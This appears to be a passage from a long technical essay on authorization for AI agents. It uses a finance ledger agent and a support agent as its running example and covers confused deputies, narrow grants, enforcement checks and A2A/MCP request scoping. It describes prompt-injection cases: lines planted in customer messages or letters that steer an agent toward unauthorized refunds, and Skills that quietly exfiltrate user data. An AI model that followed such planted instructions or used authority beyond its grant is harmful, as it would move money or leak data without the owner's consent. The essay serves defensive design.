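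Capabilities wouldn't have stopped the compiler from writing to STAT, which its users couldn't do themselves, but nobody wanted to prevent that because it was useful. The same is true of the ledger agent, which has to read a ledger that Omar's agent can't. Capabilities could add a better way to identify the customer. If the company gave each customer who signed in a capability for their own invoices, the support agent could pass it along with the question. Typing someone else's invoice number into an email would then achieve nothing. The company would still have to make sure that each customer got the right capability.

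Gallo (2026) agrees in *Proof-of-Continuity* that joining the name to the permission prevents Hardy's accident within a single call. The problem can return in a longer chain if a program keeps a capability from one request and uses it for another. An agent would run this risk if it served twenty callers and stored what each one sent.

### Permission and authority

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, credits the computer scientist Mark Miller with developing capabilities into a general theory of how to combine programs securely. Miller distinguishes a party's permissions, which are the operations the system lets it perform directly, from its authority, which covers everything it can cause to happen, including what it can get other programs to do. Authority in this sense is what matters for Dana's refunds.

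In the database example, support has permission to execute one procedure but not to read the table. It still has the authority to learn any customer's balance, because it can call the procedure with any number. Before the accident at Tymshare, no user had permission to write to BILL through their own account, but anyone who knew the file's name had the authority to destroy it.

An administrator can find out a party's permissions by reading a list. To find out its authority, the administrator also has to know how the programs that party can call will behave. For customer_balance, this means reading one line of SQL. For Hardy's compiler, it would have meant checking every place where the program wrote to a file, a tedious but possible task.

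### Why a language model is harder to limit

All of these designs depend on the called code being fixed, so that a caller's input can only select among actions the programmer wrote into the code. A customer number selects a row, and a file name selects where the output goes. Tymshare's staff overlooked one of the possible destinations, but no file name could have made the compiler send an email. System R could likewise skip its checks on individual commands at run time because the commands couldn't change after the earlier check.

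Dana's ledger agent also contains fixed code, but the model determines which tools run and in what order, and a caller's message can influence that choice just as Dana's instructions can. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) quotes Greshake and colleagues' observation that applications built on language models "blur the line between data and instructions". A message from Omar's agent can therefore trigger a series of operations that Dana never wrote or thought of.

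Hegelich and colleagues apply Hardy's diagnosis to agents that write software. Such an agent has the authority of the person who installed it but may also follow instructions in documents it retrieves. Tallam goes further and calls every agent that acts for a chain of other parties a potential confused deputy, a description that seems to fit the ledger agent.

Earlier programs also took instructions as input, such as the queries people typed into System R. Its designers treated those queries as a special case and checked each one against the rights of the person using the system. For an agent, every request is like such a query, and neither of Db2's two rules would work for Omar. Under the strict default, the ledger agent would use the rights of Omar's agent, which has none in the ledger. If the default were overridden, the ledger agent would use Dana's rights for any message.

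SQL is also much easier to check than English. Before running a command, a database can check whether it reads or deletes data, and from which table. Nobody can reliably predict from a paragraph of English which tools a model will use, and the same paragraph may produce different tool calls on different days.

The tool calls are easier to control because each has a name and a set of values that ordinary code can inspect. If an enforcement point has a record of which caller a tool call is for and what Dana has agreed to let that caller do, it can check the call on arrival, much as System R checked a typed query.

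## What a narrow grant states and how a call is checked against it

An enforcement point can compare a tool call with what Dana agreed to only if somebody has written her agreement down in a form that software can read. A narrow grant is that record. Dana's grant to Omar's agent fills in ten fields:

| Field | Dana's grant |
|---|---|
| Issuer | Dana, for the finance department |
| Caller | Omar's support agent |
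| Callee and version | The ledger agent, version 3 |
| Function | Invoice status |
| Limits on arguments | One customer number, for a customer with an open support ticket |
| Permitted tool set | The ledger's status lookup |
| Form of the answer | Paid, due, overdue or refused |
| Expiry | 30 days after issue |
| Number of calls | 20 a day |
| Passing on | Not allowed |

Any request outside these terms gets the reply "refused".

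### What each field prevents

If a grant doesn't name its issuer, the enforcement point can't tell whether whoever issued it had the right to, and Omar could write himself a grant to Dana's ledger. The company also wouldn't know whom to ask when the grant looked out of date.

A grant that doesn't name its caller works for anyone who can reach it. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* that MCP servers frequently store an authorization without recording which caller it was for, so a malicious agent elsewhere can take over a trusted session and run commands. At Dana's company, a marketing agent could look up invoices using a permission she meant for support.

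The callee field has to identify a version as well as an agent. If Dana later replaced the status lookup with a tool that returns the whole invoice, a grant without a version would cover the new tool even though nobody had considered it. With a version, the grant would stop working until she renewed it, which is a minor nuisance.

The function limits what the caller may ask for, and the permitted tool set limits what the callee may do to answer. A creator who fills in only the function is trusting the callee to take only the actions the request needs. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for unneeded actions in Skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that add an ability to an agent. One Skill records its user's work sessions. When asked for a graph of the last seven days, it should only read that record and draw the graph, but it also sends the report to an outside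 Telegram account and collects network settings and command history. The study confirmed actions beyond the user's request in 6,590 of 68,312 Skills, or about one in ten.

Existing systems often don't limit a call's arguments. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. With ordinary OAuth scopes, the bank can ask the user only whether the agent may make transfers, so a user who agrees also allows other amounts and recipients. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports a similar gap in the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which developers use to build agents. All three let a developer choose an agent's tools, but by default none checks the values in a tool call against a policy before running it. In a test with a simulated merchant, LangChain's standard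 code accepted a well-formed request to change the payout account to an attacker's.

Sharma and colleagues doubt that anyone can write good limits in advance, because amounts and recipients combine in too many ways and some values, such as "a quarter of my Citi balance", don't exist until the work is under way. This objection is serious for an agent that does whatever its user asks, but it matters less for Dana, whose function takes a single number. Software can also check her limit when a call arrives, so she doesn't have to list the permitted customers beforehand. Bucci and Lu similarly recommend checking authority at the time of the action, because circumstances may have changed since the issuer granted it.

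If Dana didn't fix the form of the answer, the model could add the amount owed or the customer's address. The daily limit of 20 calls means that a misbehaving caller can look up at most 600 of the ledger's 40,000 invoices in 30 days. The expiry date ends the connection if everyone forgets about it and nobody renews it. If Dana didn't forbid passing the grant on, Omar's agent could give it to a contractor's agent that she has never heard of.

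### The condition in symbols

Let A be the set of operations that the callee's credentials allow. An operation here includes its values, so a refund of $50 and a refund of $60 are separate members of A. Let P be the part of A that the function needs. In Dana's case A contains every read of every invoice, every possible refund and every email she could send, while P contains only the status lookups, one for each customer. Let L be the operations whose values the grant currently allows, which for Dana means those about a customer with an open ticket. Finally, let C be everything the caller can cause through the callee. The grant succeeds if

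C ⊆ P ∩ L

or, in words, if everything the caller can cause lies within both P and L.

If C contains any part of A outside P, the caller has inherited some of the creator's authority, and if C equals A, it has inherited all of it. A milder failure occurs when C stays within P but goes beyond L, as when Omar's agent can check customers who have no ticket. A read-only service account makes A smaller but doesn't by itself bring C within P.

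Dana could satisfy the condition by refusing every request, but the grant would then be useless. C must also include the lookups that Omar's agent properly needs.

Nobody can work out C in advance, but an enforcement point that checks every tool call and allows only those in P ∩ L keeps C within that set.

Dana can look for P by experiment. *Aletheia* (2026) tests the permissions that rules for coding agents request. It runs a task with all of them, then reruns it from the same starting point with one removed. The agent still receives the original instructions and may find another way to finish. If the result passes the task's tests, the agent didn't need that permission. Wu and colleagues similarly call an action unnecessary if the task still succeeds without it. But removing one permission at a time can mislead when either of two tools would do the job, because each looks unnecessary and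 a creator who removed both would break the function.

A service may not offer a permission that matches P. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, used Microsoft's and Google's tables of what each permission allows to search for the smallest set of permissions that would cover each of several thousand tasks. For 29.8–33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the company's interface to its business data, there was no single smallest set, because several sets would do and each allowed something the others didn't. The same was true of 3.2% of Google's tasks. For example, to read basic information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, an agent can hold a permission covering 286 operations, 144 of which change something, or one covering 565 operations, 61 of which change something. Which is narrower depends on whether the creator worries more about what the agent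 can see or what it can alter. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so these percentages don't show how often a working agent meets the problem. But a creator in Dana's position may well have to give her agent's account a permission that is too broad and rely on the enforcement point to impose the remaining limits.

### Four requests

Mellafe Zuvic built a program called ScopeGate that checks each tool call in a fixed order. It looks for the tool on a list, compares the values with those allowed, applies a ceiling to any payment, and requires a key that stops the same payment from running twice. If a check fails or causes an error, the call doesn't run. Dana's enforcement points could follow the same pattern, with extra steps for the caller and the answer:

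1. Dana issued the grant, it hasn't expired, and the ledger agent is still version 3.
2. The caller is Omar's support agent, and it has made fewer than 20 calls today.
3. The request is for the invoice-status function.
4. The request contains one valid customer number and nothing else, and that customer has an open ticket.
5. Each tool call from the model is a status lookup for the same customer.
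6. The answer is "paid", "due" or "overdue".

The endpoint runs steps 1 to 4 before the model reads anything. A2A has no field for the function, so Dana must require callers to put the function and the customer number in fixed places in the message.

Suppose customer 1187 has opened a ticket about a payment reminder. In its seventh call of the day, Omar's agent asks for that customer's invoice status. The request passes the first four steps, and the model calls the status lookup with 1187. The ledger returns "overdue", and Omar's agent receives that word.

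Next, Omar's agent asks for a list of all unpaid invoices. If it asks for a listing function, the request fails at step 3. If it instead asks for invoice status and writes "all" as the customer number, step 4 stops it, provided the software accepts only valid numbers, rather than just rejecting known bad values. ScopeGate's first version rejected payments above the ceiling but accepted an amount recorded as "not a number", because that value never counts as greater than the ceiling. Mellafe Zuvic found the fault with a set of 48 attacks, none of which got past the corrected version. He was testing his own program, but any check of this kind should accept only valid values.

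The third request, for a refund, also fails at step 3 if Omar's agent makes it openly. A line about refunds planted by a customer would more likely arrive inside an otherwise proper request. Step 4 prevents this because the message may contain only a number. If Dana had allowed a free-text note, the line could reach the model, and the model might call the refund tool. Step 5 would then block the call because the refund tool isn't in the permitted set.

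Finally, Omar's agent asks for the status of customer 2045, who has no open ticket. The caller and function are correct, and the number is valid. Only the ticket system shows that the answer should be "refused". *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a set of tests for workplace agents, relies on the same difficulty. Each of its 142 tasks has two versions with different authorization, and in 140 tasks the agent starts from identical text in both versions. A program that judged by that text alone could get both versions right in at most two tasks. A model judging the request about customer 2045 would have the same problem unless it could see the ticket system.

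The open-ticket rule protects customer 2045 only if Omar's agent can't open tickets. If it can, a planted line could lead it to open one for customer 2045 and then ask again. Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of a policy come from a model's output, even indirectly. By that standard, the check should count only tickets that a signed-in customer or staff member opened.

### How well models write permissions

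Dana can write one grant by hand, but a company with hundreds of connected agents would probably want a model to draft its grants. Some agents already set permissions for subagents, the helpers they create during a job. Several studies from 2026 measured how well models do this.

*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuthBench, a test built from 120 realistic command-line tasks. A model reads the task, looks at the files, and decides which of them an agent may read, change or run. People reviewed the correct answers, and programs checked whether the task still worked and whether an attack succeeded. Leading models often left out permissions a task needed while granting others that were unused or sensitive, so a general instruction to be stricter or more generous wouldn't fix the problem. More reasoning only made each model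 more consistent in its own kind of mistake.

Yan and colleagues got better results by splitting the work into two passes. The model first simulates carrying out the task and lists everything it might need, then checks whether each entry is necessary. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that tended to grant too little, and lowered the success rate of attacks for every model tested. Dana could draft her permitted tool set the same way.

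*ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested models as managers. The manager can read only text and open only some of the files, so it has to create subagents and give each one a set of tools and a list of files. Every manager gets the same subagents, so runs differ only in the manager. Twelve models worked through 41 scenarios with 258 questions in all. Every model's subagents opened fewer than half of the files it had granted them. The managers did much better with broad distinctions, and all but the weakest model rarely gave file-changing tools to subagents that only needed to read.

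*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) uses Skills to train models to set better permissions for subagents. Skills are more useful for this than records of finished work, because their instructions often list the tools and files for each step, while the records show which files a subagent opened but not which ones it needed. The researchers had one model turn Skills into practice tasks with step-by-step procedures, then carry out the tasks through subagents with explicit permissions. Another check by a model discarded runs with errors, leaving 2,871 of 4,413. The researchers then removed the procedures from these runs and trained two smaller models on them, so that the smaller models had to work out the permissions from the task.

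The table shows four of the models that Xiong and colleagues tested, then Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the larger of the two trained models, which took the same test.

| Managing model | Granted tool types that subagents used | Granted files that subagents opened | Questions passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 76.4% | 49.2% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.8% | 45.7% | 69.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.9% | 47.5% | 63.6% |
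| GLM-5.2 | 67.4% | 44.4% | 66.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, before training | 59.9% | 35.4% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, after training | 73.3% | 59.5% | 56.6% |

After training, the Qwen model granted files more precisely than any of the twelve, although ten of them passed more questions. In a scenario about a disputed land boundary, the original model gave an image analyst a whole folder and three tools. The trained model gave the analyst two satellite images, the file describing them and one reading tool, and it passed all five questions, while the original passed four. When the researchers removed only the permissions from the training examples, the model did worse than before training, with 27.0% of granted files opened and 40.7% of questions passed. So the improvement seems to come from seeing good permissions, not just from more practice at managing.

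The measure has the same weakness as the records of finished work. A manager gets a perfect score if its subagent opens every file it receives, even if the subagent didn't need them all. A manager that grants one file when the job needs two also gets a perfect score, although the missing file may show up as a failed question. AuthBench is better evidence on missing permissions because its answers were reviewed.

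Xu tested a narrower skill by giving six leading models a list of grants that would each let an agent do a task and asking them to pick the one that gave the least additional authority. In 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, the models avoided any grant that was plainly larger than another on the list. But they picked the grant with the fewest operations only 74.1% of the time, and 18.1% of their choices allowed at least twice as many operations as that grant. In a related test, the models picked the narrowest grant 54.6% of the time when they saw only the names, and 79.9% of the time once they saw how many operations each grant allowed. Names such as "read invoices" probably mislead people in much the same way, so a creator approving a drafted grant should see what it allows.

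Dana's task is easier than most of these because her grant covers one function that stays the same for a month, while a manager has to guess what a subagent will need for a job nobody has done before. She can test the grant with a few requests and correct it before Omar's agent calls.

### A purpose in words and a scope that software can check

Dana wants support to be able to answer customers' questions about their own bills. Software can't check that purpose directly, so her grant checks for an open ticket instead. This can block a proper question, because a customer who telephones about a bill may have no ticket. It could also allow a customer with a ticket to ask about a neighbour's bill if the neighbour has a ticket too. Bucci and Lu observe more generally that a credential may state what a system is allowed to do without recording the purposes and conditions behind the permission, so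 the system can comply with the credential while departing from what the issuer meant.

Models can help turn a purpose into rules, but *AutoCedar* (2026) warns that a policy written by a model can run and read correctly while giving access that nobody approved. It tested models on 316 requests for rules in Cedar, a language for access policies. When a model wrote the policies directly, they could express 253 of the requests but decided only 109 of those correctly. AutoCedar breaks the wording into small, precise statements for review, then uses a program to check the policy against them. Its policies expressed 270 requests and decided 268 correctly.

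The wording also matters. *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (2026) tested how accurately models turn help-desk requests into structured access changes. Accuracy ranged from 24.2% to 96.9% depending on the model, and fell as requests became more abstract. Several models were nearly perfect on simple requests that needed no context.

Sharma and colleagues found that specific instructions reduced how often their system needed the user's approval. A model in the system translates each task into exact rules for the calls it should involve, and any other call needs approval. With the original wording, 71 of 100 tasks ran without a further question to the user. The other 29 lacked some detail, such as which Slack channels were the "necessary channels" for a colleague to be added to. After the researchers filled in these details, all 100 ran without further questions. With either wording,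 the system stopped all 634 calls that departed from the tasks. The researchers built the test and reworded the tasks themselves, so other people's instructions would probably do less well. Omar's agent may call at night, when nobody is available to approve anything, so a vague rule in Dana's grant would lead to more refusals.

Some conditions can't be written as rules, such as whether a customer's message is really about a bill. Dana could have a model judge that. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports that models check permissions better when they have the scope in writing. *SudoBench* (2026) favours having software make every refusal that a program can decide, and found that models also need training to fail less often on authorized requests. Dana would do best to run the model's check after the others and allow it only to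 refuse calls, so that a mistake by the model could leave a customer without an answer but couldn't widen the grant.

She can also make the rule match her purpose more closely without using a model. If Omar's agent had to send a ticket number instead of a customer number, the enforcement point could identify the customer from the ticket. The ticket would then work like a capability for that customer's invoices.

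## Whether the called agent may do what the caller could not

Dana's grant lets Omar's agent learn the status of invoices that the agent has no permission to read. Some designers of authorization systems would forbid this by applying an intersection rule, under which a call may use only the permissions that every party in the chain has. Dana's grant instead follows a service rule, under which the called agent may use its own authority within the granted function, even if the caller lacks that authority. Omar's agent therefore gets an answer when it asks about customer 1187, whereas software that follows the intersection rule would refuse the request.

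### The case for intersection

The argument for intersection starts from the claim that nobody should get through an intermediary what they couldn't get directly. Otherwise, anyone the ledger's access controls blocked could ask Dana's agent instead. The argument also assumes that what an agent does in response to a request counts as the requester's act, so a customer whose message leads the ledger agent to issue a refund has in effect issued it. An agent answering a request should therefore be able to do only what the requester could do. When a request passes through several agents, the same limit applies at each step, leaving only the operations that all of them may perform.

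Tallam turns this into a rule that software can apply. Each request carries a record of its whole chain, called a composite principal, which starts with the party that made the original request. For each party, the record gives the permissions it held when it delegated the work, and how long they last. If K₀ is the set of permissions of the first party and Kₙ that of the last, the agent at the end may use only

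K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

after the software has removed any permissions that have expired. Adding another agent to the chain can shrink this set but never enlarge it, so an attacker who takes over one agent gains no more than the chain up to that point allowed. Tallam concludes that the rule makes a confused deputy impossible, because the deputy's privileges can't exceed the caller's.

Surapani and colleagues also want every action to stay within what some person delegated, partly so that this person can contest it afterwards. Intersection is also practical because companies already keep lists of who may do what, and software can compare them without anyone writing a grant.

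*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a related rule for an agent that hands part of its task to another. The first agent must pass on only the strict subset of its permissions that this part of the task requires, so that a break-in at the last agent can't spread through the whole system. The rule limits the permissions the second agent receives from the first, but doesn't by itself remove any it already had.

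### Types of delegation

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, distinguish six ways for a person or agent (the delegator) to let an agent (the delegate) act for them:

| Type | What the delegate may do | Example at Dana's company |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Anything the delegator may do | The ledger agent uses Dana's whole account |
| Scoped | Some of what the delegator may do | It reads invoices but can't issue refunds |
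| Conditional | Act only while a condition holds | It works only inside the company's network |
| Depth-bounded | Pass the authority on a fixed number of times, or never | It may create a helper, which may not create another |
| Temporal | Act only for a set time | Its authority ends after 30 days |
| Group | Act only after several people approve | Two finance managers must agree first |

A delegation can combine several of these. Dana's grant is scoped, conditional and temporal, and its permitted depth is zero.

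In Ibrahim and Li's model, an agent may open a resource if three conditions are met. The agent's authority must come from a user who may open that resource, the agent must have an active session in the right part of the organisation, and the delegation must cover the resource. In their example, Bob, who may view a folder, delegates to an agent for an hour. The agent loses access when the hour is up, or earlier if someone ends its session in that part of the organisation.

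This is also an intersection, but its chain starts with somebody who has access to the resource, whereas Tallam's starts with whoever made the request. The ledger agent would pass Ibrahim and Li's test because it gets its authority from Dana, who may read the ledger. But it would also pass if Omar's agent asked for every invoice, because their rule for viewing a folder doesn't depend on who called the agent.

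### The intersection rule applied to the ledger

Under Tallam's rule, the chain for Omar's question consists of the customer, the support agent and the ledger agent. The customer has no permissions in the ledger. The support agent may read and answer that customer's messages. The ledger agent may read invoices, issue refunds and send mail from Dana's address. No operation is on all three lists, so the ledger agent must refuse everything, including the one question Dana wants it to answer. Moving the ledger agent to a read-only service account wouldn't help, because the customer and the support agent would still lack the necessary permissions.

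A defender of the rule could reply that the company should give Omar's agent permission to read invoices. If support ought to know this information, the ledger's own list of permissions should show it. This would have the advantage of letting an auditor see who can learn what without studying Dana's agent.

But permission to read invoices covers every line of every invoice, while the grant covers only a one-word status. With that permission, Omar's agent could also read the ledger directly, bypassing Dana's checks on tickets, the number of calls and the form of the answer. And since the customer is in the chain, the company would have to give customers permissions in the ledger too.

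The ledger's administrators might be able to offer a narrower option, such as a database view that shows only the payment status of customers with open tickets. Omar's agent might then not need Dana's. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, model restricted access in the same way, as ordinary access to a second object whose behaviour implements the restriction. However, if the database evaluates the view with its definer's rights, as System R did, it reads a table for an agent that can't read the table itself. The agents would then follow the intersection rule only because the database followed the service rule.

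Miller and Shapiro also give a reason to doubt the claim about intermediaries. In their example, Alice may read a password file and Bob may not, but the system's rules let Alice send Bob copies of the text, so Bob has authority without permission. They don't treat this as a failure of access control. Programmers deliberately write programs that give callers only part of the programs' own access to an object, and if we ignored such programs, a system would seem less able to enforce security policies than it is.

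The claim about intermediaries is more defensible if it means that an intermediary should give someone only what the person entitled to share it has agreed to share with them. Taken literally, the claim would also rule out bank tellers. The narrower version allows Omar's question but not a request for a refund.

### When a deputy is confused

Recent formal definitions of the confused deputy mostly follow the stricter version. Gallo begins with four conditions: a user lacks a right, a deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy uses the right because of the request. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines the attack in nearly the same way. In its example, an employee who can't open the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent looks it up with its own permissions. Siu, He and colleagues conclude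 that the agent should have used the employee's permissions.

That is surely right about the salaries, but the customer_balance procedure described earlier meets the same conditions, since it reads a table for an account that can't read it directly. The compiler in Hardy's story meets Gallo's four conditions even when it records its statistics, as Tymshare wanted. By these definitions, almost any service that does something its customers can't do themselves is a confused deputy.

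Gallo deals with this later in the same paper by counting what a requester is entitled to cause, as well as what the requester may do directly. A deputy is confused only if it applies its authority to a target named in the request, for an action that the requester wasn't entitled to cause. A payment gateway isn't confused when it moves money for someone who has no rights in the bank's systems, because a person entitled to pay a bill is entitled to cause that transfer. The compiler isn't confused when it writes its statistics, because that is its own housekeeping.

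With this change, Omar's question is legitimate if his agent is entitled to cause a status lookup, but someone else has to decide whether it is. The definition also relies on a correct translation between different systems' terms. "Invoice status for 1187" has to become an instruction to read certain fields of certain ledger records. If the translation produced permission to read any invoice, Gallo would call that a mistake in the policy, and the call would still satisfy the formal rule. So the refined definition works only if something like Dana's grant already exists and is correct.

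Other definitions include the callee's consent more directly. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), Rajani, Garg and Rezk gave what they believed was the first formal definition of when a program is free of such attacks. A programmer can mark a section of code as endorsed, meaning that the party whose authority it runs under is willing to act for someone else. The definition doesn't count endorsed code as a source of attacks. This works well for fixed code, because the party can read in advance what it will do. But endorsing the whole ledger agent would cover anything its model did.

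*Type-Confusion Security* (2026) attaches consent to individual functions. Each function has a declared minimum level of trust for its callers, and a call from a less trusted place is an attack. Dana could declare that support may call the status function and only finance may call the refund function. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly describes an agent that accepts an unauthorised request as legitimate. That description wouldn't apply to a request that Dana had approved.

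*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) bases its definition on intention instead of a comparison of permissions. Under that definition, injected text manipulates an agent into using its legitimate authority for a purpose nobody intended. This fits the ServiceNow case better, because the administrator there had every permission that the agents used. But software can check only the intentions that Dana wrote down.

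These definitions suggest a condition for telling a service from an attack. A callee may use authority that its caller lacks if someone entitled to share that authority has agreed in advance to this operation, with these values, for this caller. Tymshare's staff agreed that the compiler could write statistics in its home directory, but not that users could choose a file there. Dana has agreed to status lookups but not refunds.

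Dana's agreement also counts only if she had the right to give it. She is allowed to read invoices for her work, but her company might not want her to decide which other departments learn what is in them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest "meta-permissions", which govern the permissions a party may grant to others. With these, the company could let finance staff permit other departments to look up statuses, but reserve for itself the right to permit refunds.

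### Putting the grant into the chain

The intersection rule can accommodate such an agreement. In *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis*, Gallo (2026) considers an action with two causes, each with its own authority. If one cause carries only the permission α and the other only β, the action can ordinarily use neither. Gallo points out that this empty intersection doesn't invalidate either cause, but combining their authority requires a separate, explicitly authorized step. Omar's request and the ledger agent's credentials are two such causes, and Dana's grant could authorize the combination.

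*Agent-ZTA* (2026) intersects the scopes of the delegations along a path, a constraint it describes as already established. This gives a useful result if the path starts with Dana. Her grant to Omar's agent covers status lookups for customers with open tickets, and the agent can request no more than that from the ledger agent. The intersection therefore contains those lookups and no refunds. It is empty only if the software counts just what each party can do directly and ignores Dana's grant.

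### What the service rule depends on

A mistake in the permitted set does more harm under the service rule. Suppose Dana means to share only an invoice's status but permits a lookup that returns the whole invoice. Omar's agent has no permission to read invoices, so it would still get nothing under the intersection rule, but it would get the whole invoice under the service rule.

The callee also has to stay within the list, and its credentials can't ensure this. Gallo proves that a system can't have all of these properties:

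- Agents can hold authority of their own as well as what comes with a request.
- The system decides whether to allow an action only by looking at the authority the agent holds.
- No request can make an agent use authority that the request doesn't carry.

Suppose a finance manager properly asks the ledger agent for a refund, and a customer plants a line requesting the same refund. The agent would use the same credential for the same operation in both cases, so a check based only on the credential and the operation must allow both or refuse both. Companies could instead give agents no authority of their own, but Gallo considers that impractical, and it would also end services like Dana's. The remaining option is to check which request caused each action.

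Dana's enforcement point has this information if it keeps Omar's calls separate from the rest of the ledger agent's work. It could lose it if the agent saved text from Omar's request and acted on it an hour later, while working for finance. Gallo (2026) concedes in *Beyond Proof of Possession* that a manipulated agent might present an action caused by a request as its own, which would put the action outside the request's limits. Gallo adds that preventing this requires software that checks every protected action and correctly identifies its cause.

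Identifying the cause is difficult when a model chooses the action. Siu and colleagues include a function that identifies which pieces of text led to an action, but they present it as an ideal that real systems can only approximate. Passing capabilities instead of names doesn't remove this difficulty. Rajani and colleagues proved that capabilities stop many attacks in which an adversary names the target, but not all attacks in which the adversary influences the deputy's choice less directly.

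Several good grants can also together allow something that none of their issuers would have approved. Omar's agent could get payment statuses from Dana, addresses from the sales department and complaint histories from its own records, and then compile a list of late payers and where they live. Surapani and colleagues list the lack of limits on this kind of accumulation among the main gaps in existing systems. Dana can limit how often Omar's agent calls hers, but she can't see what data it has obtained elsewhere.

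The intersection rule has a gap much like the one in the ServiceNow case. If a finance manager who may issue refunds has the ledger agent summarise a customer's letter, a refund request planted in the letter can succeed, because the letter's author isn't in the chain. In Gallo's *Full Provenance* model, the letter would count as a cause of the refund, and the rule would block the refund. But the rule would also block nearly everything else the agent did because of the letter, unless someone had authorised an exception. A limit on what each function may do is therefore still useful, even when every party has ample permissions.

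### Handing over a task or offering a service

The intersection rule suits an agent that delegates part of its own principal's work. Suppose Dana asks the ledger agent for a list of March's unpaid invoices, and the agent creates a helper to collect them. The helper is doing Dana's work, so it shouldn't need any permission she lacks, and permission to read March's invoices is enough. If it could do more than Dana, she could use it to get around the limits on her own account. The employee who asked about salaries is in a similar position, since nobody in charge of the personnel database had offered to answer that question.

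Omar's support agent has no access to the ledger, so it calls finance, which keeps the ledger and decides which questions about it to answer. The service rule fits here. Requiring the caller to have access already would defeat the purpose of the call.

Ibrahim and Li's model of delegation borrows from contract law, which also recognises this difference. A delegator assigns a duty, a delegate performs it, and a third party, the obligee, is entitled to receive the result. Omar's agent is closest to the obligee, who doesn't need access to what the delegate uses to produce the result.

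A single request can involve both rules. The ledger agent answers Omar's question as a service, but if it creates a helper to do the lookup, the helper carries out part of the ledger agent's task. The helper should receive permission only to look up the status of customer 1187, even though the ledger agent can read every invoice.

Software can't reliably tell from a message which rule should apply, because a colleague handing over a task and a stranger asking for a service may use the same words. Intersection is the safer default, with the service rule reserved for callers who have a grant. A finance manager could then use the ledger agent to issue a refund she is allowed to issue herself. Omar's agent could get the statuses its grant covers, and an agent with neither permissions nor a grant would get nothing.

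## Access to one function compared with access to a whole endpoint

Omar's agent can use its grant only if Dana's software can distinguish invoice-status requests from all others. Products that connect agents often don't make this distinction. They record which agents may send messages to the ledger agent's endpoint, and the ledger agent's model then interprets each message.

### What Omar's agent could cause

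With endpoint access, Omar's agent can send any text, and the ledger agent can use any of its tools to respond. With function access, Omar's agent can ask only for an invoice's status, and only the status lookup runs. The table compares the two, assuming that the ledger agent uses Dana's account and no other software checks its tool calls.

| What Omar's agent might try to cause | Endpoint access | Access to the status function |
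|---|---|---|
| A status for a customer with an open ticket | Possible | Possible |
| A status for any other customer | Possible | Possible, unless the grant also limits the customer |
| A copy of a whole invoice | Possible | Blocked |
| A refund | Possible | Blocked |
| An email from Dana's address | Possible | Blocked |
| Use of a tool that Dana connects next month | Possible | Blocked |

"Possible" here means that some request would succeed, even if Dana's instructions lead the model to turn down most attempts.

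Creators probably overlook the last row most often. If Dana connects a payroll tool for her finance colleagues, support's endpoint access extends to payroll that same day, even though nobody decided it should.

An advantage of endpoint access is that a caller can ask about things the creator never foresaw. If a customer says she paid twice, for example, the ledger agent could look through several records to find out why. For finance staff, who can all read the ledger anyway, this flexibility may be the main reason to build an agent.

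### Skills in an A2A request

Dana can list the status function as a skill on her agent's card, and A2A 1.0 lets her declare security requirements for each skill. She could declare that invoice status requires the scope `status.read` and refunds require `refund.write`.

But a caller has no standard way to say which of these skills it wants. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for version 1's data formats, lists eight fields in a message, and none of them is for naming a skill. Four identify the message, its conversation, its task and any related tasks. The other four hold the sender's role (client or server), the content, optional metadata and a list of any protocol extensions used. The same reference calls skills "largely a descriptive concept".

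*Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*, from AGNTCY, an open-source project that builds identity software for agents, draws the same conclusion from the specification. A skill's requirements appear only on the card, not in the request, so the callee has to infer the skill from the request's content. The task the callee opens in response doesn't specify the work either.

Suppose Omar's agent presents a token with the `status.read` scope and sends this message, shortened here:

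```json
{
  "messageId": "m-17",
  "parts": [{ "text": "Please refund customer 1187's last invoice." }]
}
```

A gateway, software that inspects requests before they reach the agent, can read the token's scope but can't determine which skill the message needs. Requiring both scopes for every message would block Omar's legitimate questions, while accepting either would let the refund request through. The gateway could use a model to classify the text, but a planted line might mislead that model too. The scopes are useless at the endpoint, but software between the ledger agent's model and its tools could still check them.

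Google Cloud, for example, requires a single permission to send an agent a message, the permission to run a session, regardless of what the message asks for.

A2A's designers left this gap deliberately. According to AGNTCY, the specification requires an authorization check on every operation, such as reading or cancelling a task, but lets each agent's implementer decide the rules. An implementer who wants to authorize particular operations must also decide how to identify them. This is reasonable for a protocol meant to handle open-ended work, since one request may need several skills or none of those on the card. Ghumare notes that A2A still doesn't define what skills mean, and that builders have to match tasks to agents with their own model or routing table. Two companies could therefore both enforce limits on skills and still be unable to call each other's agents.

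### Tool names in an MCP request

An MCP request names the tool it wants. If Dana published invoice status as an MCP tool, Omar's agent would send something like this:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "invoice_status",
    "arguments": { "customer": 1187 }
  }
}
```

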